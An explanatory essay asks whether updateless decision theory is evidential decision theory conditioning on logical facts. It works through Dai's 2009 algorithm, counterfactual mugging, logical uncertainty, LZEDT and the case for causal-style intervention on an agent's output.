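# Is updateless decision theory evidential conditioning on logical facts?

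## Evidential expected utility and Dai's 2009 algorithm

According to almost every version of decision theory, an agent that is unsure what its acts will lead to should choose the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent performed the act, holding fixed everything the act does not cause.

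Updateless decision theory (UDT) is newer than evidential decision theory and comes from outside academic philosophy. Wei Dai described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong, as a design for a computer program that has to choose its own output. The program works out what would follow if it returned each possible output, then returns the one with the best consequences.

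People disagree about how to read that "if". A deterministic program with a given code and input can return only one output, so which output it returns is a mathematical fact. If Dai's question asks for a conditional probability given a mathematical proposition, then UDT is a form of EDT. The question might instead ask what else would change if one set the output directly, which is closer to CDT. Dai's text may also commit to neither reading.

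### Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

Let a be an act, o an outcome, U(o) the utility of that outcome, and P the agent's probabilities. EDT ranks acts by

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) U(o).

Here P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, P(o and a) divided by P(a), and it has a value only if P(a) is greater than zero. CDT puts an intervention where EDT has a condition:

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | do(a)) U(o).

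The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. To find P(o | do(a)), one cuts the arrows that run into the act, sets the act to a, and recomputes only what lies downstream of it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the same operation on a system of equations, where one deletes the equation that determines the act and replaces the act with the constant a in the others. Evidential decision theory then maximises E(U | A = a), and causal decision theory maximises E(U(a)). The conditional expectation is the average utility among agents who in fact do a, so it also reflects whatever else tends to be true of them. E(U(a)) is the average utility across the whole population if something from outside made everyone do a.

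Another way to write the formulas shows how narrow the disagreement is. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, split the state of the world into factors C that lie causally downstream of the act and factors K that do not. EDT and CDT become

EDT: Σ_K P(K | a) Σ_C P(C | K, a) U(K, C, a)

CDT: Σ_K P(K) Σ_C P(C | K, a) U(K, C, a)

and they differ in one term. EDT lets the act count as evidence about things the act cannot affect. CDT leaves the probabilities of those things where they were.

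Ordinary language has both kinds of supposition, as an example from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows. Suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who supposes this in EDT's way adds it to their other beliefs, including the belief that Hitler never used such weapons, and infers that something prevented their use, perhaps sabotage. Someone who supposes it in CDT's way asks what would have happened if Germany had succeeded in building them, and will probably conclude that Hitler would have used them.

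For most choices the formulas agree. The standard case where they do not is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use, the predictor is right 99% of the time. With utility equal to dollars, EDT gives

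one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

and the agent takes one box. Under CDT the contents of the opaque box are not downstream of the choice, so the probability that it is full is some number r whichever act one considers. One box is worth 1,000,000r and both boxes are worth 1,000,000r + 1,000. Taking both wins by $1,000 for every value of r.

EDT would favour one-boxing even if the predictor were much less accurate. The probability of a full box given one-boxing only has to exceed the probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. A difference between two conditional probabilities also decides Dai's main example, where it is much less clear what kind of probabilities they are.

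### Why a program's output has to be uncertain

EDT's formula needs P(a) to be above zero for every act under consideration. This is easy to grant for a person in ordinary circumstances, but much harder for a deterministic program that has its own source code and a complete description of its surroundings. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, point out that a sufficiently accurate description of such a setting gives probability zero to every act the program will not take. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show that if P(a) = 0, then P(o and a) = 0 too, so the conditional probability is 0/0. An agent that knows what it will do therefore cannot use EDT's formula to compare that act with any other.

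This gap already appears in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent who starts out certain that she will take both boxes cannot condition on one-boxing, so she takes both. Likewise, she takes one box if she starts out certain that she will, so her prior about her own choice determines what she does, regardless of the payoffs.

Using proofs instead of probabilities here can lead an agent to choose the worse option. Such a program would look for theorems of the form "if I output a, the result is x" and pick the output with the best x. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five yields some amount x and taking the ten yields some amount y, with x greater than y. If it finds one it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Suppose there were a proof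 of the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". Given enough time, the agent would find the proof and take the five. The first half of the sentence would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic a conditional with a false antecedent is always true. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and the agent's formal system can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem (1955), whenever a system can prove that a sentence is true if it has a proof, the system can prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, so the agent finds it and takes the five even though the ten is worth more.

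In both failures, the agent can become certain of its own act before it has compared the alternatives. The usual remedy is to allow it logical uncertainty, which means assigning probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements that are already true or false. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a computer whose program one knows. One can be unsure of its output because one has not seen its input, such as the result of a coin toss, and then only observation will help. But one can also know the input and be unsure because one has not done the calculation, for example if the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Thinking longer would settle that without any new observation. Dai's program is in this second position with respect to itself, because it has its code and input but is still doing the calculation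 that will determine its output.

Soares and Fallenstein mention a cruder way to keep P(a) above zero, which is to introduce some chance of physical error. Their example shows why the source of the uncertainty matters. An agent is almost certain to take a poor option and would take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the best option, it has probably been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset. Its conditional probabilities are well defined, but they mostly describe what happens when the hardware is damaged, not what the best option would lead to if the agent were working normally.

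Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Its axioms require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, and every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", implies every theorem. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a theorem, so a reasoner who fully obeyed the axioms would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Seven years after Dai's post, Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial solution. Their procedure treats the probability of a mathematical sentence as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and it sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. They also say that any such method should provide conditional probabilities that at least approximately obey Bayes' theorem, which an evidential reading of UDT needs. However, the procedure's guarantees are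 mostly about the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is not a decision-making algorithm.

### The algorithm

None of this was available in 2009, and Dai did not try to develop it. He assumed that the program has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that somehow forms beliefs about mathematical questions too hard to settle outright, and he called the handling of logical uncertainty an open problem.

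In the post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a string of bits X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must choose an output string Y. Running S would not settle the choice, because the question is what S ought to be. Dai therefore considers the consequences of S returning Y on input X rather than some other string Z.

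Some consequences are easy to trace. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and one can follow how the rest of its run differs from the run it would have had with Z. Dai names these computational consequences. A wider class, logical consequences, extends to programs that never call S. Such a program might call a different subroutine S′ that always gives the same output as S, gives only the first bit of S's output, or agrees with S on only some inputs. The choice of output for S makes a difference to how all of these programs run. Predictors come into the theory through logical consequences, because a good prediction of S is itself a computation whose result is logically related to what S returns, even if nobody copied S's code to make it.

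The physical universe is modeled as another program, which runs S somewhere inside it. An agent unsure which universe it lives in cares about a list of such world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on. Each program Pi has an execution history Ei, which is a full record of how it runs. The agent's preferences are given by a utility function U on the entire list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.

With these parts in place the procedure is short. When S receives X, it takes each possible output Y in turn. The mathematical intuition module inspects the world programs and produces a probability distribution P_Y over lists of histories. S then returns the output Y* for which

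Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

is highest, with the sum running over all possible lists. Dai describes this as a brute-force search only to keep the description simple, and treats the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty as a placeholder until someone finds the right method.

It is easy to miss where the agent's uncertainty about the universe has gone. Suppose the agent's preferences about one world program do not depend on what happens in another. Then, Dai says, a probability for each program and a separate utility function for each will represent them. Write w1, w2, … for the probabilities and u1, u2, … for the utilities. The utility of a whole list is then w1u1(E1) + w2u2(E2) + …, and the quantity that S maximises becomes

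Σ_i w_i Σ_{E_i} P_Y(E_i) u_i(E_i).

The weights w_i are part of the utility function and do not change with Y. If the world programs are deterministic and include all their starting data, each has only one possible history, and P_Y is spread over several only because the module has not computed which one is correct. Every probability in P_Y is then about mathematics. This is why the dispute over UDT concerns conditioning on logical facts, and why the way agents condition on ordinary evidence cannot settle it.

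McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the design in tidier notation. The mathematical intuition becomes a function M of three arguments: an input X, an output Y, and a list of histories E. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the list of histories if the algorithm were to return Y on receiving X. The algorithm computes

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

for each Y and returns the Y with the highest value. McAllister asks only two things of M, that its values are never negative and that for each pair X and Y they add up to 1. A footnote adds that the workings of the intuition, including how far it has access to the code of the world programs, are no part of the formalism.

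Dai named this version UDT1 after proposing a successor in 2010, UDT1.1, which ranks whole input-output maps where UDT1 ranks single outputs.

### What the program does with its input

UDT1 never conditions on its input X. An ordinary Bayesian agent, on seeing X, would discard the possibilities in which it does not see X and scale up the rest so that their probabilities sum to 1. UDT1 keeps the weights that the world programs had before any input arrived, and X determines which of S's many outputs is being chosen. Dai lets S ignore a world program that never calls S with X, but only if that program is also logically independent of the output. Ignoring it saves effort and cannot change the ranking, because the program adds the same amount to the total for every Y.

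One might worry that an agent built like this can never learn anything. Dai's second example answers the worry. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and someone draws them one at a time without putting them back. Before each draw S receives the list of colours so far and returns a probability that the next ball is red. Its score on that draw is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up, and the aim is to maximise the average total over all the orders in which the balls might come out. Let x be what S returns when the list so far is a single red ball. This output affects the score only in the orders that begin with red, which are half of them. In four ninths of those the next ball is red as well, so the part of the average that depends on x is

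½ × [4/9 log x + 5/9 log(1 − x)],

and that is highest at x = 4/9. A Bayesian who conditioned on the first ball would give the same answer. All that conditioning would do here is remove the factor of ½, and the factor makes no difference to which x is best.

The two methods come apart when S's output on X matters in a run of the world where S never receives X.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's first example is such a case. It comes from Nesov's earlier LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging*, in which Omega, a perfectly honest being who is very good at prediction, tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, Omega predicts whether the agent would have paid when asked, and gives the agent $10,000 if so. The agent then learns that the coin landed the first way, so paying will bring nothing in return.

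Nesov has Omega ask for the money on tails. Dai has Omega ask on heads, and turns the story into a short world program that takes the result of the coin as its argument. The agent's balance starts at $100. On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it instead calls Omega_Predict, which predicts what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". The agent's utility is its final balance, and the heads and tails runs each have weight one half.

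S has received "heads" and must pick an output. On the heads run there is nothing to be unsure of: the balance ends at 0 if S pays and at 100 if S refuses. The tails run depends on Omega_Predict, whose code Dai leaves out, and here the mathematical intuition module has to provide numbers. Let p be the probability it gives to Omega predicting payment if S pays, and q the probability it gives to Omega predicting payment if S refuses. Then

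pay: ½ × 0 + ½ × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

refuse: ½ × 100 + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 5,000q

and paying is better whenever 5,000(p − q) is more than 50, which is to say whenever p − q exceeds 0.01.

With a perfect predictor, p is 1 and q is 0, so paying is worth 5,050 and refusing 100. Paying can still be better when the predictor is poor. If Omega is right 51% of the time whichever way S decides, paying is worth 2,600 and refusing 2,550. The two options tie at an accuracy of 50.5%, which is barely better than chance, and refusing is better only below that.

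An agent that conditioned on its input would, after receiving "heads", give the tails run probability zero and compare a balance of 0 with a balance of 100. It would refuse whatever the values of p and q, since neither appears in its calculation. UDT1 pays because it still gives the tails run a weight of one half after receiving the input. This follows from the design under either reading of the module's "if".

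The reading matters for p and q. If Omega_Predict works by running an exact copy of S on "heads", any sensible module will assign 1 and 0, since two runs of one deterministic program on the same input cannot differ. If Omega has instead studied programs similar to S and uses a rule of thumb that is usually right, S's output may be good evidence about the prediction, but it is not obvious that this is enough. Dai requires that choosing "give $100" as the output "makes it more likely" that Omega_Predict returns the same thing. A causal theorist could have written those words, and an evidential theorist could accept them as an imprecise description of correlation. McAllister's phrase "were to return" has the grammar of a counterfactual, though the formal conditions on M don't mention counterfactuals.

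On the evidential reading, p is the probability that Omega_Predict(S, "heads") returns "give $100" given that S("heads") returns "give $100", and q is the probability of the same prediction given that S("heads") returns a refusal. Both would come from a single distribution over mathematical statements, by the same division that gave 0.99 and 0.01 in Newcomb's problem. On the counterfactual reading, the module sets S's output directly to each value and recalculates whatever depends on it, as functional decision theory does, so a mere correlation between S and Omega's rule of thumb might not affect p and q. Neither calculation had an agreed mathematical definition in 2009. The counterfactual one still lacked a definition in 2025, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which describes the idea of a deterministic algorithm having produced a different output as not yet well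 defined. UDT1 needs p and q to choose in this problem, but it is unclear whether they are conditional probabilities or something else.

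## The case that the theory is evidential

Dai later described UDT as a variant of EDT in which the act is the proposition "this source code implements this policy", where a policy assigns an output to every input the program might receive. He also said he originally specified the theory as "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution". If so, p and q are ordinary conditional probabilities.

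In the notation of the 2009 post, this amounts to

P_Y(E) = P(E | S(X) = Y),

where E is a list of execution histories and P is a single probability distribution over histories and mathematical statements together. The 2009 post does not ask for this much. It lets the module produce a separate distribution for each output, and nothing has to connect them. If they all come from one P, they must satisfy

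Σ_Y P(S(X) = Y) P_Y(E) = P(E),

so averaging them, with each output weighted by how likely S is to return it, has to give back the probability that E had to begin with. McAllister's two requirements on the function M do not include this. The evidential reading is therefore a stricter theory than the one Dai published.

Counterfactual mugging shows how the module would get its numbers. Suppose that the program, partway through its calculation, gives these probabilities to the four ways in which its own output and Omega's prediction might turn out:

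| | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal |
|---|---|---|
| S pays | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| S refuses | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The probability that S pays is 0.40, so p = 0.36/0.40 = 0.9. Likewise, q = 0.06/0.60 = 0.1. Paying is worth 50 + 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,550, and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000 × 0.1 = 600. The program therefore pays, although it initially assigned refusal the higher probability. Calculating p and q this way doesn't require knowing why the two computations tend to agree.

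Dai's word is good evidence of what he had in mind, but weaker evidence about the theory other people took from the 2009 post, since he gave it years later and the post leaves the module unspecified. His reasons matter more. He gave them when someone asked why he held this view, which was part of why he had declined to co-author Yudkowsky and Soares' paper on functional decision theory. Conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant to him, and he knew of no compelling argument for counterfactuals based on causal graphs. He granted that evidential UDT had unresolved problems and was glad for others to study the causal alternative, but he was not convinced that the solutions lay there. Elsewhere he recommended using the evidential version, because it is simpler, until there is conclusive evidence that it is not good enough.

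Simplicity alone would not persuade a causal theorist. Dai's other reason does more work, and it begins with a difficulty in EDT itself.

### An agent that knows its own algorithm

In a common description of EDT, the agent supposes that it saw itself doing some act and performs a Bayesian update on that. In 2013 Dai asked how this update could work for an agent that knows it uses EDT. His question contains the following argument.

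1. EDT can value an act only if the act has a probability above zero.
2. An ideal Bayesian is certain of everything that follows logically from what it is certain of.
3. The agent is certain of its own algorithm and of its input.
4. The algorithm and the input together imply a single act.
5. So an ideal Bayesian in this position is certain of its act, and every other act has probability zero.
6. So an EDT agent that knows its own algorithm can compare acts only if it has logical uncertainty.
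7. In particular, it must be unsure what its algorithm returns on its input. To condition on an act is to condition on a statement about that.

The last line is very close to what Dai's program computes about itself. A theorist who adapts EDT to an agent with access to its own source code ends up with something like UDT's mathematical intuition module.

One reply to Dai was that the agent supposes only that it *sees itself* doing the act, not that EDT recommends it. This doesn't help an ideal Bayesian. If the agent is certain that it follows EDT, then seeing itself do something implies that EDT recommends it. The agent could still imagine a world in which EDT recommends something else, but that is the sort of operation CDT performs when it cuts the arrows into an act, not a Bayesian update.

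Premise 3 is easier to dispute. People do not know their own algorithms, so a person can give every available act a positive probability without being unsure of any mathematics. Dai accepts this gap in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), where the problems he had hoped to see solved include how humans, without source code to reason about, could reason about the logical correlations between their choices and those of others. The argument therefore applies to programs, which UDT is meant for, but how much of it applies to other agents remains open.

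Dai also noticed a circularity. What the agent should expect given an act depends partly on how EDT agents behave, which in turn depends on what they expect. Jessica Taylor describes the same problem in terms of computation in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. A fully Bayesian EDT agent would have to construct every possible world before conditioning on its act. Each world contains a running copy of the agent that must do the same, so the construction never ends. An agent with logical uncertainty can assign probabilities to what the copies return without running them, just as one can assign probabilities to the value of a distant digit of π.

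The argument establishes less than Dai's view of UDT requires. It shows that an evidential agent with full self-knowledge must condition on a mathematical statement under logical uncertainty, but not that a program choosing its own output must be evidential. A program that sets its output directly and recalculates the consequences doesn't need each output to have a positive probability, so premise 1 doesn't apply to it.

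### Why the condition concerns source code

An EDT agent might avoid mathematics by conditioning on the proposition "I do a" and treating "I" as a term that needs no analysis. Dai considered this and thought it would run into "all kinds of problems", so he replaced the proposition with a logical statement of the form "source code X outputs Y". This replacement is the only reason he needs a logically uncertain distribution to condition with.

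Counterfactual mugging shows one of the problems. On the tails run nobody asks the agent for money, so there is no payment for "I pay" to describe. The computation that matters on that run is inside Omega. If "I" refers only to the agent standing in front of Omega, the proposition leaves that computation out. If "I" also refers to the computation, someone has to specify which things in the world count as "I", and treating "I" as a basic term doesn't help with that. The statement S("heads") = "give $100" avoids the choice because it is about the program, and it has consequences wherever anything runs or predicts the program.

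Someone objected to Dai that Newcomb's problem seems to need none of this, because an ordinary description of the game, including who the agent is and how reliable the predictor is, gives all the probabilities that EDT uses. But whoever writes that description has already settled the hard part, which is identifying the agent and how much the prediction depends on her choice. Dai wants a program that could work these things out from a description of a universe in which nobody has labelled the agent.

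A puzzle from Garrabrant's *Conditioning on Conditionals* (2017) shows another advantage of the statement about source code. Suppose an EDT agent chooses single acts but doesn't update on its observations. It wants to condition on taking a certain act given a certain observation, without conditioning on having made the observation. The obvious proposition to use is the plain conditional "if the coin lands heads, I pay", which logicians treat as true whenever the coin lands tails.

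This candidate wrongly changes the probability of heads. Suppose the coin is fair and the agent thinks that, if it lands heads, the agent is 90% likely to pay. The conditional "if the coin lands heads, I pay" is then false only if the coin lands heads and the agent refuses, which has probability 0.05. Given that the conditional is true, the probability of heads is 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. The conditional "if the coin lands heads, I refuse" is false only if the coin lands heads and the agent pays, which has probability 0.45. Given that this conditional is true, the probability of heads falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. The agent would therefore treat its refusal as strong evidence that the coin had landed tails.

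Conditioning on Dai's proposition, by contrast, leaves the probability of heads at one half, so long as the prior treats coin tosses and arithmetic as independent. Whether S returns "give $100" on the input "heads" is a fact about S that is the same whichever way the coin lands. In the 2009 design, conditioning could not change the coin's probability in any case, because Dai put the weights of the heads and tails runs into the utility function.

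A theory that conditions on source code still uses EDT's formula and changes only what counts as the act. *Is EDT correct*, a post that uses the name "logical EDT" for EDT with logical uncertainty in its model of the world, questions whether there is any other kind of EDT. If a predictor trained on an agent's past behaviour is told that the agent did a, it will revise its probabilities for whatever led to a, and there is no reason for mathematical facts to be an exception. An EDT agent would have to be specially designed not to revise its probabilities for those facts. This is plausible for agents that learn their models of the world. It also means that the logical part of UDT is no reason to place the theory outside the evidential family. The remaining difference from textbook EDT is that UDT does not update on its input.

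### The formula over maps

Dai's phrase "implements this policy" refers to whole maps, as in UDT1.1. Let π be a map from inputs to outputs, and let S = π abbreviate the statement that S(x) = π(x) for every input x. The evidential version of UDT1.1 ranks maps by

EU(π) = Σ_E P(E | S = π) U(E)

and, on receiving X, returns whatever the best map assigns to X.

An ordinary EDT agent that has received X would use P(o | X, a), but this theory, like UDT1, does not condition on X. It is therefore evidential in its use of conditional probability and updateless in the distribution it starts from, and these two features are independent.

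Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) state both versions of UDT as conditional expectations in *Understanding Trust*, so the formula is not only a reconstruction. In their notation, π* is the agent's actual policy. After observation o, UDT1 chooses the act a that maximises E(u | π*(o) = a), while UDT1.1 chooses the policy π that maximises E(u | π* = π). Both expectations are taken under the prior. They say that they avoid an explicit notion of causality to be faithful to the spirit of UDT, which they associate with "a more evidentialist conception of decision theory".

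Demski and colleagues also address an obvious worry about the notation. If π* is the agent's actual policy, then "π* = π" seems to be a tautology when π is that policy and a contradiction otherwise. They answer that inside an expectation, π* is a symbol in the agent's own internal language. A child can wonder whether the number of planets is eight without wondering whether eight is eight, because the child doesn't yet know which number the description "the number of planets" picks out. Similarly, the agent has a name for its policy and a set of explicit tables that might be that policy, but it hasn't yet worked out which table the name refers to. Demski and colleagues gloss π*(o) = a as something like "I do a". That is closer to the formulation Dai rejected than to his statement about source code, though in their setting the name and the policy are given from the start and the question of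 what "I" refers to doesn't arise.

A small theorem of theirs shows, using only conditional expectations and no causal notions, that a UDT1.1 agent in a fair environment never strictly prefers to modify itself. An environment is fair if policies with the same effective behaviour have the same conditional expected utility. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that behaves identically from the outside and modifies nothing, so the self-modifying policy can at best tie with it. The result depends mostly on the fairness assumption, and they call the theorem unsatisfying because a single maximisation chooses everything at once, so no part of the agent has to trust another.

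Both their definitions are circular, since π* appears on each side. They remark that quines, programs that can refer to their own source code, resolve the circularity. That answers part of Dai's 2013 question. The definition can refer to itself without harm, but the program still needs probabilities for what it will do.

### Acts with probability zero

A program can condition on each of its possible outputs only while it is logically uncertain which one it will produce. If it worked out its output before comparing the alternatives, the conditional probabilities for the other outputs would again be 0/0. In *EDT vs CDT 2*, Christiano (2018) treats the problem of conditioning on the impossible as an important argument for CDT, which he had left out of an earlier defence of EDT. Dai points to that discussion as relevant to his own position.

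Taylor had made this point against the earlier defence. Her example was an agent choosing between five and ten dollars, whose model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the five. Conditioning on taking the ten then gives a meaningless value. If that value happens to be low, the agent takes the five, which makes its model correct. CDT always gives a definite answer here, but the answer may be odd, because in a deterministic universe the counterfactual for the act the agent doesn't take is a world in which some physical law fails.

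Taylor then noticed that the agent can believe the ten would turn out badly only if it takes the ten with probability zero. If it takes the ten with any probability ε above zero, the expected payoff given the ten is exactly ten dollars, so that expectation is also ten in the limit as ε goes to zero. She therefore allows an agent to have probability zero for an act only if the agent's conditional expectations are limits of cases in which every possibility has positive probability. She proves that an EDT agent of this kind takes the ten. The idea resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, where a strategy has to remain sensible if the players have a tiny chance of making a mistake. Other designs have the agent explore by actually taking each act now and then.

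The repair may not extend to UDT, because Taylor leaves open whether her construction can be combined with logical uncertainty, which UDT would need. Also, a positive probability guarantees that the conditional probability exists, not that it is accurate. Suppose S pays with probability 0.001 and the right value of p is 0.9, so that payment together with a correct prediction has probability 0.0009. If the module's estimate of that joint probability is 0.0005 too low, p comes out as 0.4. In the table for counterfactual mugging above, an error of the same size would move p only from 0.9 to about 0.899. Small probabilities are hard to avoid when ranking maps, because 20 possible inputs with two possible outputs each give 1,048,576 maps, and their probabilities have to add up to 1.

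### Oesterheld's LZEDT

The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld reached a similar theory without knowing that Dai regarded UDT as evidential. He came to it through his interest in naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a physical world that contains the agent itself. Part of that problem is to connect the agent's point of view to particular places in the world, so that it knows which physical events are its own observations and acts. Oesterheld proposed a theory called LZEDT that doesn't need this connection. He thought it was equivalent to the most natural evidential form of logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes UDT. In these theories, an agent chooses as if it were choosing the output of its algorithm.

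Dai replied that the original UDT already contained this approach, and asked what LZEDT added, since it seemed more complicated. Oesterheld answered that, as far as he knew, UDT had no full formal specification, because its counterfactuals came from an unspecified mathematical intuition module. He thought LZEDT seemed easy to specify given a solution to naturalized induction. He conceded that UDT would be easy to specify too if it was simply the updateless and evidential member of the family, but he had not seen anyone describe it that way. He suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, might understand UDT differently than Dai did.

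Oesterheld named two differences between the theories. Like UDT1 but unlike UDT1.1, LZEDT does not explicitly optimise over policies. It is also not logically updateless. A logically updateless agent does not update on mathematical facts it has worked out, just as a UDT agent does not update on the result of a coin toss. Suppose Omega decides whom to pay by the parity of a digit of π that neither party knew beforehand. An agent that has since calculated the digit, and updates on it, gives no weight to the other parity and keeps its $100. A logically updateless agent still uses the probabilities it had before the calculation, and may pay.

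It is far from clear that anyone knows how to build the second agent. A reply to *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* quotes the researcher Martín Soto on the difficulty. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's algorithm on the observation she did not receive without creating an inconsistency. With a digit of π, the simulated agent may compute the parity and find that what Omega told her is false. Omega would have to alter part of her computation to prevent this, and there is no principled way to choose which part. Evidential conditioning seems to need only a probability distribution from before the calculation, though that distribution raises problems of its own.

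The exchange is mixed evidence about what UDT is. Oesterheld independently arrived at a theory that Dai recognised as essentially his own, which suggests that someone who takes EDT seriously would naturally settle on the evidential version. But a specialist who knew the UDT literature had read the module as a source of counterfactuals, and was surprised to hear that its inventor preferred a purely evidential variant.

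### Arguments and doubts since then

Dai said that he knew of no compelling argument for the causal alternative. Demski argues against it in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, where he claims that he can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss, against any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Suppose, for example, that an agent expects $10 conditional on doing an action *a*, but its counterfactual expectation for *a* is $6. A bookmaker can sell it, for nearly $10, a contract that pays whatever *a* brings and is void if the agent does something else. If the agent later prices the contract by its counterfactual expectation, it will sell the contract back for a little over $6. It then loses almost $4 if it does *a* and gains nothing if it doesn't.

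Demski concludes that counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, and that EDT therefore gives the correct counterfactuals. If he is right, the two readings of Dai's "if" cannot differ in a rational agent, at least where the condition is well defined. But the argument does not work for acts of probability zero, and the expected loss shrinks as the act becomes less probable. A causal theorist can also refuse to price bets with the expectations she uses to choose acts. Demski adds that EDT agents do silly things in a case called Troll Bridge.

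The evidential version still lacks the distribution it is supposed to condition. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, the market-like procedure of Garrabrant and colleagues, and find that it does not support a suitable version of UDT. One obstacle is the prior, because UDT judges its options by early probabilities, and a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything when it has done little computation. An agent that computes for longer gets better conditional probabilities, but it also comes closer to knowing what it will do.

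Another obstacle is the size of the agent's belief state. If thinking changes what the agent knows, then its "observation" has to include its entire state of belief, and its policy has to specify what it does in each such state. At any given time, a logical inductor has probabilities for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed them all would be far longer than any of them. The agent therefore has no probabilities for the statements that UDT requires it to condition on. Demski and colleagues sketch further rules that might extend its beliefs to such sentences, and conjecture that these rules would be enough. Demski's earlier attempt with Soto produced a version of UDT, though by their own account not a very good one.

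Dai, too, has become less confident. In 2023 he wrote that he was not sure UDT was even on the right track. In the same post he listed "logical conditionals vs counterfactuals" as an open problem, asking how to define each and whether the definitions lead to reasonable decisions. In a later comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he wrote that being updateless about ordinary facts fits well with the view that all possible worlds are real, but that it is unclear what view of reality would fit logical uncertainty or logical counterfactuals. He has not withdrawn his account of what he meant in 2009, but he no longer treats simplicity as a way to decide between conditioning and its alternatives.

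## The case for intervening on the output instead

Dai knew of no compelling argument for counterfactuals based on causal graphs, but Yudkowsky had offered him an argument for them in August 2009, soon after the first post on UDT. A program that learned it had returned an output could infer a good deal about why. Yudkowsky thought a program that only supposes the output, to see what would follow, must not make some of these inferences. Conditioning on the output allows all of them, while intervening on it blocks them.

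### Drescher's problem

The argument grew out of a discussion of timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of functional decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) summarized TDT as choosing as though one controlled the logical output of an abstract computation. Gary Drescher, who had written about similar problems in *Good and Real* (2006), responded with an example.

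An agent can choose one of seven actions, A1 to A7, and action Ai is worth exactly i. After working out that A7 is worth 7, the agent considers A6. It knows that it maximises utility and that it could have 7, so it soundly infers that if it chooses A6, A6 must be worth at least 7, even though A6 is worth 6.

Drescher traced the contradiction to the false premise that the agent chooses A6, and concluded that the agent has to ignore some of what it knows while considering it. If it ignores the value of A6, it can infer that A6 is worth at least 7. If it ignores the fact that it maximises utility, it can value A6 at 6, as it should. He thought decision theories differ in which facts the agent should ignore. Under CDT, it can use physical law and the past and present state of the world, except facts about its own decision-making. He thought EDT leaves this unspecified. Drescher proposed that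 the agent ignore whichever facts it would do best to ignore, but Yudkowsky objected that an agent already needs a decision theory to work out what "best" means.

Yudkowsky's own solution, in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), uses Pearl's graphs. CDT cuts the arrows into the physical act. TDT cuts the arrows into the logical output of the agent's calculation, and ranks actions by

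Σ_o U(o) P(this computation yields a □→ o | rest of the universe).

The boxed arrow stands for the counterfactual "if the computation yielded a, then o would come about." The payoffs and the agent's habit of maximising utility lie upstream of the output, so setting the output to A6 doesn't change what the agent believes about them. It does change everything downstream, including the physical act and any prediction that depends on the same computation. Yudkowsky suggested that cutting the output's upstream links may also be necessary to prevent an infinite regress, since the formula would otherwise have to model its own output to determine it.

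He did not think the blocked inference was always bad. An agent that forgot its decision and then heard from a trustworthy person that it had chosen A6 should conclude that it had calculated a higher expected utility for A6. But an agent that is still deciding has made no such calculation.

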